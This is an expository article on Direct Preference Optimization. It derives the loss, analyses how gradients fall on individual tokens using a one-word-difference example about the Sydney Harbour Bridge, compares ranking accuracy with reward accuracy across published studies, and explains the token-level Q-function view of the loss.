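# How well preference-learning losses capture fine differences between model responses

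## How a comparison between two responses becomes a training signal

Large language models first learn by predicting the next piece of text across a very large corpus. A model at that stage continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further, often using comparisons between responses. They collect two responses to a prompt, and a person or another model marks the better one. The better response is called the chosen response and the other the rejected response, and together with the prompt they form a preference pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations of good answers.

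A label of this kind carries at most one bit of information about two whole texts, which may each be hundreds of words long. The loss, the formula that training tries to minimise, affects how much of the difference between those texts the model learns. The best-known loss for preference pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced.

### Responses as strings of tokens

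A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these token probabilities, and its logarithm is therefore a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

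Here π is the model, x the prompt, y the response, y_t its token at position t, and y_{<t} the tokens before that position. The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. A response of thirteen tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about one in eight thousand.

DPO trains one copy of the model and keeps another frozen at its starting point. The loss measures how the trained copy changes relative to the frozen one, which is called the reference model.

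### The Bradley-Terry model

DPO rests on a statistical model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden numerical quality, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

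Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}) is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by one is preferred with a probability of about 73%, and one whose reward is higher by two with about 88%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons alone cannot determine the absolute level of reward. The derivation of DPO relies on this invariance.

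### Deriving the DPO loss

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons. They then have the language model generate responses and adjust it to raise their reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

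The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses and grows as those probabilities diverge. The constant β controls the strength of the penalty. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives 0.1 as the usual starting value for β in DPO.

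This problem has an exact solution. Because the KL term is itself an average over responses from π, both terms fit inside one expectation, and dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right]$$

The reward term is the logarithm of exp(r/β), so it can move into the denominator of the fraction, where it multiplies π_ref. That product does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), gives a proper probability distribution:

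$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The term Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. The best model is therefore π*, which is the reference model with the probability of each response scaled up or down according to its reward.

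Nobody can compute Z(x) directly, since it sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more than 10^45 responses of exactly ten tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and subtraction removes it. Putting the trainable model π_θ in place of π*, and choosing its parameters θ to make the observed labels as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss for a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l:

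$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \hat r_\theta(y_w) - \hat r_\theta(y_l), \qquad \hat r_\theta(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Training averages this loss over all pairs and uses no separate reward model. The implicit reward of a response, r̂_θ(y), is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the two models, and m is the reward margin.

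The derivation is exact if the model can represent any distribution over responses and the judges' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that rewards written as log-ratios can represent every pattern of preferences that the Bradley-Terry model allows, provided the reference model gives every response some probability. Neither result establishes what a real network learns from a limited set of pairs. The loss depends only on the margin, which training can widen by raising the probability of the chosen response, lowering that of the rejected one, or moving both in the same direction at different rates. Because the margin measures change from the reference model, a positive margin does not guarantee that the chosen response is more probable than the rejected one.

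### One weight for every token

Because the log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens, so is the margin:

$$m = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})} \;-\; \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}$$

To evaluate the formula, a training program runs both responses through the trained model and the reference model. For every token in a response, it subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the trained model's, then adds up the differences over that response. It leaves out the prompt tokens. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) interpret each term in the sum as a reward for its token.

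The gradient gives the direction in which each training step moves the parameters. For one pair it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\right]$$

A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the log-probability of every token in the chosen response and lowers that of every token in the rejected response, as far as the shared parameters allow. The coefficient β σ(−m) in the gradient is a single number for the whole pair, so a wrong date and a comma in the same rejected response get the same weight. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes this coefficient as constant across all tokens within each response.

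The factor varies between pairs and over time. At the first step, the trained model equals the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero, and so is the margin. With β at 0.1, the factor is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for every pair, whether the two responses differ in one word or in all of them, and whether the judge found the choice obvious or very close. As a pair's margin grows, its factor shrinks, reaching about 0.012 at a margin of two.

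Although the loss weights all tokens equally, some contribute much larger gradients than others. A model computes a token's probability from raw scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) derives the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to these logits. If the token has probability p, the absolute values of the gradient's components add up to 2(1 − p). This total is 0.02 for a token with probability 0.99 and 1.8 for a token with probability 0.1, ninety times as much. Most words in fluent text are easy to predict from the words before them, so a few surprising tokens supply much of the gradient.

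However, a token's surprise is a poor measure of its importance. An unusual but harmless phrase has a large gradient, while a factual error to which the model assigns high probability has a small one. The rule also affects the two responses differently. A chosen token's gradient shrinks as its probability rises, but a rejected token's gradient grows as its probability falls, limited only by the shrinking factor β σ(−m). These gradients are with respect to the logits. How far the parameters move also depends on how the network produces the logits at each position, which 2(1 − p) does not capture.

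### A pair that differs in one word

Suppose a user asks about the Sydney Harbour Bridge, and the chosen response is "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 and carries road and rail traffic". The rejected response is identical except that it wrongly gives the year as 1923. If each word and each year counts as one token (real tokenisers often split numbers into pieces), each response has thirteen tokens, with six before the year and six after it.

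Take the six tokens before the year. The word "opened" follows the same prompt and the same four words in both responses, so the trained model gives it the same probability in both, and so does the reference model. Its two log-ratios are identical, and the margin subtracts one from the other. The result is zero at the start of training and at every later step, whatever the parameters, so the gradient of the difference is zero too. The shared opening has no part in the loss. (Its probability can still drift, because the later tokens change parameters that the whole sentence depends on.)

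The loss works as desired at the year, the one token that matters in this pair. The contexts are still the same there, but the tokens differ. Both probabilities come from one set of logits, so the difference between their logarithms is the logit of 1932 minus the logit of 1923. The gradient therefore raises the first logit, lowers the second by the same amount, and leaves the others unchanged. The factor 1 − p drops out, so the size of the gradient on these two logits doesn't depend on how confident the model was in the wrong year.

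The six tokens after the year, "and carries road and rail traffic", are also the same in both responses, but their terms no longer cancel. They follow 1932 in the chosen response and 1923 in the rejected one, so the network's internal state differs. At the first step the terms are zero, because the model being trained and the reference model still agree, but their gradients are not zero. If the model gives "carries" a probability of 0.60 after the right year and 0.55 after the wrong one, the two gradients on the logits have total sizes of 0.8 and 0.9. DPO raises the probability of the phrase after 1932 and lowers it after 1923, although the bridge does carry road and rail traffic and no judge objected to those words. Because the contexts are so alike, the two updates oppose each other in the same parameters, and the net change depends on how differently the network represents the two sentences.

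*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyses pairs with this structure, where a single token differs and the text on both sides is identical. It uses a simplified model in which training adjusts the predictions at each position directly. The paper also finds that, to a first approximation, training leaves predictions before the differing token unchanged and increases the chosen token's probability at that position.

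The example also shows how slowly the margin grows when two responses differ by one word. Suppose training raises the probability of 1932 from 0.60 to 0.80 and cuts that of 1923 from 0.20 to 0.05, a clear improvement. The two log-ratios are about 0.29 and −1.39, and with β at 0.1 their difference adds only 0.17 to the margin. If the later words contribute nothing, the factor in the gradient falls from 0.050 to 0.046, so the pair keeps more than nine tenths of its original weight. For the year alone to produce a margin of two, the odds of 1932 against 1923 would have to grow by a factor of e^20, or nearly 500 million. Two long responses that differ throughout can reach the same margin through small changes spread over hundreds of tokens.

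### Three meanings of a fine difference

Writers on preference learning use words like "subtle" or "fine-grained" for at least three properties of a pair, and these properties can come apart.

Two responses can differ so little in wording that they share nearly all their tokens, as the bridge sentences do. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies a practical case in which a model extracts information from a text as a structured record. A correct record and an incorrect one have the same brackets, field names and formatting, and differ only in the few tokens that hold a label or a link. Such a small change in wording can make a very large difference in quality. One wrong label can make a medical record useless, and the wrong year makes the bridge sentence false.

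Two responses can instead differ only slightly in quality. Two competent summaries of one article may share almost no phrases, while readers prefer one of them only 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.2 in the Bradley-Terry model. Revealing a gap this small takes many repeated judgements, because a single label is the same whether one response is slightly better or much better. Wang and colleagues make the related point that the usual loss for training reward models on human comparisons weights all pairs equally, however far apart the scores are.

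The difference can also lie in one part of the response. A long solution to a mathematics problem may fail because of one wrong step, but the rejected text differs from the chosen one almost everywhere because it comes from a separate attempt with its own phrasing and layout. Dutulescu and colleagues observe that a rejected response is rarely entirely wrong. It may contain valid facts, correct intermediate calculations and suitable formatting, and DPO pushes down the probability of all of them. The cancellation that protects the opening of the bridge sentence helps little here, because it ends at the first token where the two responses differ.

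The two responses in the bridge pair differ greatly in quality but only slightly in wording, and the error is in one place. The pair is easy in one respect, because anyone comparing the texts can see where the error must be. When the responses are two independent attempts at a proof, neither the label nor a word-by-word comparison shows where the error is.

### Where such losses are in use

Published training recipes from late 2025 and 2026 often place DPO between supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports gains at each stage from training the reasoning versions of the Allen Institute for AI's open models in that order. *Thomson* (2026) describes two rounds of DPO before reinforcement learning, one for broad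 preferences and one for research tasks that the model carries out as an agent. It uses DPO because this instils things like output format and the model's identity with fewer resources. The order varies. *Limite 1B* (2026) applies one pass of a length-normalised DPO to a small model straight after training it to imitate a larger one.

Other developers don't use preference pairs. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that went directly from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, because a program could check the answer to every prompt in the training set. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, developers working on checkable reasoning and on agents often skip preference tuning. DPO-type losses therefore serve mainly as an intermediate stage and as a tool for qualities that no program can check.

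Most of the pairs in these recipes look nothing like the bridge pair. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists the preference data behind Olmo 3. About half of it, 125,000 pairs, uses a method called delta learning, which relies on a clear gap in quality between the two responses. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the winner and the loser from the outputs of 23 models, and 10,000 more are conversations of several turns. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training on a related Olmo dataset in which the chosen response comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. The first DPO run lowered the model's accuracy, and the developers got a useful result only after switching off two mechanisms that balance work between parts of the network. Pairs like these differ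 widely in quality and almost everywhere in wording, so the gains that developers report from them are weak evidence about how well the same loss handles a single wrong year.

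## Ranking accuracy: does the trained model prefer the better response?

A language model prefers one response to another if it gives that response a higher probability. Its ranking accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which it prefers the chosen response. DPO trains the reward margin, which measures how far the model's preference for the chosen response has shifted from the reference model's. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. The same pair can count as correct under one measure and incorrect under the other.

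Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −100. The rejected response is then ahead by 20 nats (one nat is a factor of e, about 2.7, in probability). Training raises the chosen response to −112 and lowers the rejected one to −107. The two log-ratios are 8 and −7, so with β at 0.1 the margin is 1.5. The loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.20, and the pair counts as a success for reward accuracy. But it counts as a failure for ranking accuracy, because the rejected response is still 5 nats ahead, or about 148 times as probable as the chosen one. The reverse happens if the chosen response starts 20 nats ahead and training cuts that lead to 15. The ranking is then right, but the margin is −0.5, so the pair counts as a failure for reward accuracy.

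A long response tends to have a lower total log-probability than a short one, whatever its quality. In the example, the chosen response might have 150 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.8 under the reference model, and the rejected one 100 tokens with an average of −1.0. The chosen response then has the higher average but the lower total, −120 against −100. Length-normalised ranking accuracy compares the averages, so it counts the reference model as ranking this pair correctly.

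### Tests of public models

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced this test in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They prefer ranking accuracy to reward accuracy because developers generate text from the trained model rather than from its ratio to the reference model. They report ranking accuracy with and without length normalisation, but warn that it is unclear how anyone would generate text from length-normalised probabilities.

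The full results cover 14 open models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 7B, on 1,000 examples sampled from each of six preference datasets. The four models that had already gone through preference training scored below 60% on most datasets. On the test set of HH-RLHF, which records crowdworkers' choices between an assistant's replies, Zephyr 7B's accuracy rose from 46.2% before DPO to 46.5% after it on raw probabilities, and from 49.5% to 50.9% with length normalisation. Tulu 2 7B's accuracy fell slightly after DPO on both measures.

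Accuracy differed greatly between two of the datasets. On a synthetic set of instructions with paired answers, Zephyr's length-normalised accuracy was 94% before DPO and 95% after. GPT-2 reached 82% without any preference training. On UltraFeedback, every model scored below 4% because Chen and colleagues required the model to rank all four responses to a prompt in exactly the right order, which random guessing achieves one time in 24.

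These results are limited evidence about the loss. The developers of many of the models did not document their training data, so a low score on HH-RLHF may only mean that a model learned from other people's preferences. Judging the loss itself requires knowing what it would produce if training went perfectly, and then following a model on the pairs it trains on.

### The ranking that perfect training would give

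Suppose a share α of raters prefers the chosen response and the training data record that share exactly. The average DPO loss on the pair is then

$$-\alpha \log \sigma(m) - (1-\alpha)\log \sigma(-m)$$

Its derivative with respect to the margin m is σ(m) − α, which is zero when m = log(α/(1−α)). Writing the margin out in terms of the two models and dividing by β gives the best possible model, π*:

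$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

Chen and colleagues prove that the same formula holds for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Perfect training starts from the reference model's ranking and adds a correction whose size depends on how strongly the raters agree. If 75% of raters prefer the same response and β is 0.1, the correction is log 3 / 0.1, or about 11 nats. It can only overturn reference errors up to that size, so in the earlier example, where the reference model erred by 20 nats, the ideal model would still favour the rejected response by about 9 nats.

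The correction is small for pairs that differ only slightly in quality. It is 2 nats when raters split 55 to 45, compared with 22 nats when 90% agree. A smaller β weakens the penalty for leaving the reference model, which allows larger corrections (110 nats for 75% agreement at β = 0.01). A model can therefore rank a pair wrongly and still be optimal under DPO's objective, which is to satisfy the raters while staying close to the reference model.

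Most datasets hold a single label per pair, and DPO treats that label as if every possible rater would agree. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, so the formula has no finite answer, and the final margin depends on when the developers stop training. Estimating idealised accuracy requires several votes per pair, so Chen and colleagues used the AlpacaFarm validation set, where four people had judged each pair. They computed idealised accuracy for five values of β between 0.01 and 10, and the idealised columns below give the minimum, median and maximum.

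| Model | Observed, raw | Idealised, raw | Observed, length-normalised | Idealised, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 90 / 99 / 100% | 54% | 86 / 98 / 100% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 91 / 99 / 100% | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 67 / 93 / 100% | 54% | 73 / 73 / 97% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 91 / 99 / 100% | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% |

Measured against the medians, the gap between observed and idealised accuracy runs from 19 to 59 percentage points. The observed figures are straightforward, but some of the idealised ones are hard to accept. At β = 10, a unanimous vote, entered by Chen and colleagues as 99.9% agreement, can correct a reference model's error of only up to 0.7 nats. Zephyr's accuracy before DPO was 41.5% on raw probabilities, so an ideal of 90% would require nearly half of all pairs to have reference errors below 0.7 nats, which is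 very unlikely for responses of dozens of tokens. The length-normalised ideals are also questionable because they use per-token averages in a formula derived for whole responses. At β = 0.1, a unanimous vote can correct errors of up to 69 nats, so a gap probably remains at the settings developers use, but its size is uncertain.

The formula also assumes that the model can represent any distribution over responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a toy example where this assumption fails, in which a model with one adjustable parameter chooses among three responses. For some mixes of comparisons in the data, minimising the DPO loss puts the responses in the wrong order and lowers the average reward. This does not happen when each pair of responses occurs equally often.

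### How low the loss must go

Chen and colleagues also calculated how far the loss on a pair must fall before the model ranks it correctly. Let c be the size of the reference model's error, that is, the log-probability it gives the rejected response minus the one it gives the chosen response. Let d be the trained model's lead in the right direction, its log-probability for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one. The margin is then

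$$m = \beta\,(d + c)$$

The ranking is correct when d is at least zero, which requires the margin m to be at least βc. The loss, −log σ(m), falls as m rises, so the ranking is correct exactly when the loss is at most −log σ(βc). The table gives these values for β = 0.1. Its last column compares β σ(−m), the factor that scales the pair's gradient, with its value at the start of training.

| Reference error (nats) | Margin needed | Loss needed | Gradient factor at that point |
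|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 100% |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 88% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.31 | 54% |
| 20 | 2 | 0.13 | 24% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 1.3% |

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. If the model initially favors the rejected response by 50 nats, the loss must fall to about a hundredth of that value before the ranking changes, and by then the pair has almost no influence on training. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the term "premature satisfaction" for this weakening of the gradient while the model still ranks the pair wrongly. Some newer losses address the problem by using the ranking directly. For example, the loss in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a penalty only while the rejected response remains more probable.

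The theorem implies that rankings are easier to correct when the two responses differ in only a word or two. Suppose the reference model assigns a probability of 0.60 to 1923, the wrong date for the Sydney Harbour Bridge, and 0.05 to 1932, the correct one. If the later words contribute little, its error is log 12, or about 2.5 nats, and a margin of 0.25 is enough to correct the ranking. Large errors build up over many differing tokens. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs with the largest reference errors were much longer than the easy pairs, and that the chosen response in the easy pairs was generally indisputably better.

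### Following the pairs through training

To see how many rankings change in practice, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds for each. They searched over learning rates and batch sizes, and also over β for the two smaller models. At each stage of training, they sorted 1,000 of the training pairs by whether the reference model and the current model each ranked them correctly.

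In the Pythia run that the paper presents in detail, the loss fell steadily and the margin grew, including on pairs that stayed in the wrong order. At the point of lowest validation loss, where a developer would normally stop training, fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order had switched to the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only much later, when the model was already overfitting. Across the three model types, most of the pairs that the trained model ranked correctly were ones that the reference model had already ranked correctly.

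This is much better evidence than the scores of public models, because the pairs come from the training set itself. But it covers only one dataset and models that were small or old even in 2024, limits that Chen and colleagues partly acknowledge. HH-RLHF also has only one rater per pair, so nobody can work out from the data what share of the rankings should have changed. If raters would split almost evenly on many pairs, the ideal model would leave most of its rankings of those pairs unchanged.

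### Whether preference learning fails to learn rankings

The paper's title fairly describes the probabilities in those runs but overstates what they show about DPO's learning. Chen and colleagues write that DPO directly optimises ranking accuracy, but the loss contains the reference model's log-ratio, and it falls whenever the margin grows, whether or not the order changes. A model that widens the margin on nearly all its training pairs has learned something from the labels, even if its raw ranking barely changes. The raw ranking depends heavily on where the reference model started and on how long the responses are.

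*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports the same mismatch between implicit reward and log-probability. In a model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, the chosen response had the lower average log-probability per token in almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly. Averaging per token corrects for length, so length alone cannot explain the mismatch. The paper's own loss, also called SimPO, drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability as the reward, so the two measures always agree.

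The ranking errors that Chen and colleagues found to persist through DPO training were in the reference model's probabilities. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead describes them as rankings that the implicit reward model had wrong before training. Every implicit reward is zero at that point, so the implicit reward has no ranking to correct.

### Newer models and self-generated responses

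Nobody seems to have repeated the flip test on a model released since 2024. The closest experiment is in *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025), which trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with DPO and several other losses. They used two versions of each model. For the first, they trained the base model to follow instructions and then used the existing UltraFeedback pairs. For the second, they started from the developer's instruction-tuned model, had it write five responses to each prompt, and paired the best and worst as judged by a reward model.

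On pairs resembling the training data, DPO reached a ranking accuracy of 65% for Llama and 70% for Mistral when trained on existing pairs, and 79% and 82% when trained on self-generated ones. On pairs whose prompts and responses both came from elsewhere, accuracy was 60% and 67% after training on existing pairs, and 66% and 73% after training on self-generated ones. All of these are higher than most of the 2024 results. Self-generated data may explain the gap between the two versions, but they also started from different models. Accuracies from before preference training aren't reported, so DPO's contribution is unknown.

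Deng and colleagues also used RM-Bench, a test of subtle differences that controls for style. When the two responses differed only in content, the DPO models picked the better one 55% to 59% of the time, slightly above chance. When the better response had the worse style, they picked it only 13% to 19% of the time. Training on self-generated pairs did not improve performance on this benchmark.

Other losses scored higher, with SimPO reaching 78% for both models on the existing UltraFeedback pairs. However, Deng and colleagues treat ranking by SimPO's length-normalised score as equivalent to ranking by raw probability, which is true only when both responses have the same length. Losses that train on whole orderings can also improve ranking, as *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) reports for Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

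### Ranking accuracy and the quality of generated text

Developers mostly care about what a model writes, which they usually measure by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its response to another model's. Chen and colleagues tracked ranking accuracy and win rate while training Pythia 2.8B, with GPT-4 judging 500 responses against those of the reference model. At first both measures rose together. As the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on test data was still improving at that stage, so a developer could not have detected the falling win rate from the loss.

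Chen and colleagues then multiplied the reference model's term in the loss by a constant, from 0 (no reference model) to 2 (double weight). With a constant of 1.25 or more, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. With smaller constants, they no longer did. They suspect that increasing the margin too much damages the general writing ability the model acquired in its first stage of training.

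Two members of that team, Zhang and Ranganath (2025), later offered a more formal explanation in *Preference learning made easy*. They prove that win rate, or a variant that rescales the judge's preference probabilities, is the only measure that both rises when judges are more likely to prefer the output and weights each response by how often the model writes it. Ranking accuracy does not meet the second condition, because it scores fixed responses that the model may almost never produce.

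Training can lower the loss and rank a pair of answers correctly while making the model's output worse. Suppose a model writes a good answer 30% of the time, a fair one 40% and a bad one 30%, and the training data compare only the good answer with the fair one. After training, the shares are 15%, 10% and 75%. The loss has fallen because the good answer is now more probable than the fair one, but the model usually gives the bad answer. Fresh pairs sampled from the current model would expose this problem. Zhang and Ranganath show that even with such pairs, a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher win rate, because the loss measures how well the model predicts the labels. They advise developers to choose between saved versions of a model by win rate instead of loss.

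Optimising win rate directly does not reliably improve it. When Zhang and Ranganath did this on HH-RLHF with reinforcement learning, win rates over the starting model ranged from 34% to 70% across settings. Success depended more on how well each run optimised its objective than on which version of the objective it used.

Larger comparisons also find a weak link between accuracy and quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports little or no correlation between DPO's reward accuracy and its win rate. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), models trained on a fixed set of pairs learned to classify 60% to 70% of pairs correctly. Models trained on fresh responses stayed at or below about 50% but wrote better text. Meng and colleagues found that raising SimPO's target margin kept increasing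 reward accuracy, while the win rate rose and then fell. By contrast, Deng and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate peaked at around the same value of β in their own loss.

The evidence conflicts on whether a model writes better when its loss concentrates on the pairs it ranks wrongly. Liu and colleagues gave less weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly, and the length-adjusted win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 48.2% with DPO to 54.7%. Giving those pairs more weight made the model worse than DPO. Deng and colleagues gave more weight to pairs ranked wrongly by length-normalised probability, and their length-adjusted win rate for the base version of Llama 3 8B rose from 18.2% with DPO to 26.4%. Their loss also builds on SimPO, which alone reached 22.0%, so nearly half of that gain came from changes other than the extra weight.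 The two groups used different ranking measures and started from different models, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but together they give little reason to treat ranking accuracy as a stand-in for how well a model writes.

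## Token rewards: can one label per response identify the words that matter?

A model can learn to prefer the better of two responses without learning which words made it better. Identifying those words is the problem of credit assignment. A preference label doesn't identify them directly because it compares whole responses. But the DPO margin is a sum with one term per token, and Rafailov and colleagues show in *From r to Q* that, under ideal conditions, each term measures how much its token improved or damaged the response's prospects. They also suggest that DPO can assign credit in practice, but that claim needs much more support than the mathematics provides.

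### Writing as a series of decisions

Rafailov and colleagues treat every token in a response as a choice, whereas the original derivation of DPO treats the whole response as a single choice among all possible texts. The state s_t is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action a_t is the next token, which is added to that text to form the next state. Each token may have a reward r(s_t, a_t), and a response's reward is the sum over its tokens. The process stops when the model produces an end-of-text token.

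The value of an unfinished text, V(s), is the reward still to come if the best possible model writes the rest, minus the penalty for departing from the reference model. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the reward for writing token a next plus the value of the resulting text. The advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s). It is positive if the token improves the response's prospects and negative if it worsens them.

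In the earlier sentence about the Sydney Harbour Bridge, suppose the reference model is certain of every word except the year. It writes 1932 with probability 0.20, 1923 with probability 0.60 and other wrong years with probability 0.20. The reward for the finished sentence is 0.2 if the year is right and zero if it is wrong, and β is 0.1. The value is 0.082 before the year, 0.2 after 1932 and zero after any other year. The advantage is therefore 0.118 for 1932 and −0.082 for 1923 or any other wrong year. Every other word has an advantage of zero because only the year determines the reward, even though the reward comes at the end of the sentence.

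### Why each log-ratio is an advantage

The Bellman equation links the value of a text to the value of its continuation:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1})$$

The value of a finished response is zero. With the KL penalty, the best policy (a policy being a rule for choosing the next token, here a language model) has the same form as in the original derivation, but for single tokens:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}, \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

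Taking logarithms and substituting the Bellman equation gives the central result:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The left side is the token reward that DPO assigns, and the right side is the advantage. In the bridge example, the best policy writes 1932 with probability 0.65 and 1923 with 0.26, and the two log-ratios, multiplied by β, are exactly the advantages above. (Rafailov and colleagues include the term β log π_ref in Q. The model's logits then equal the Q-values up to a constant at each position, hence the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function".)

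When these terms are added up over a response, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Such a telescoping sum leaves only its two ends:

$$\sum_{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - V(s_0)$$

V(s_0) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between two responses to the same prompt, just as β log Z(x) did. This leaves the difference in total reward, which is all the Bradley-Terry model uses. The loss is therefore the ordinary DPO loss, and the token-level view changes only how we interpret training. The earlier proof that log-ratios can represent any Bradley-Terry preferences also applies to rewards summed over tokens.

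### Reward shaping

A token's advantage can differ from the reward that a judge had in mind for it. One grader might award 0.2 points as soon as a sentence gives the right year, while another might award them at the end of the sentence. Both give every complete sentence the same total, so comparisons between complete sentences cannot distinguish the two graders.

| Token | Paid at the year | Paid at the end | Advantage in both cases |
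|---|---|---|---|
| Words before the year | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1932 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.118 |
| 1923 | 0 | 0 | −0.082 |
| Words after the year | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End of text, after 1932 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| End of text, after 1923 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two graders' rewards differ by potential-based shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and adds Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) to each reward. These additions also telescope. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that shaping never changes the best policy. It also shows that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by the same positive number, may change the best policy unless one assumes more about the problem.

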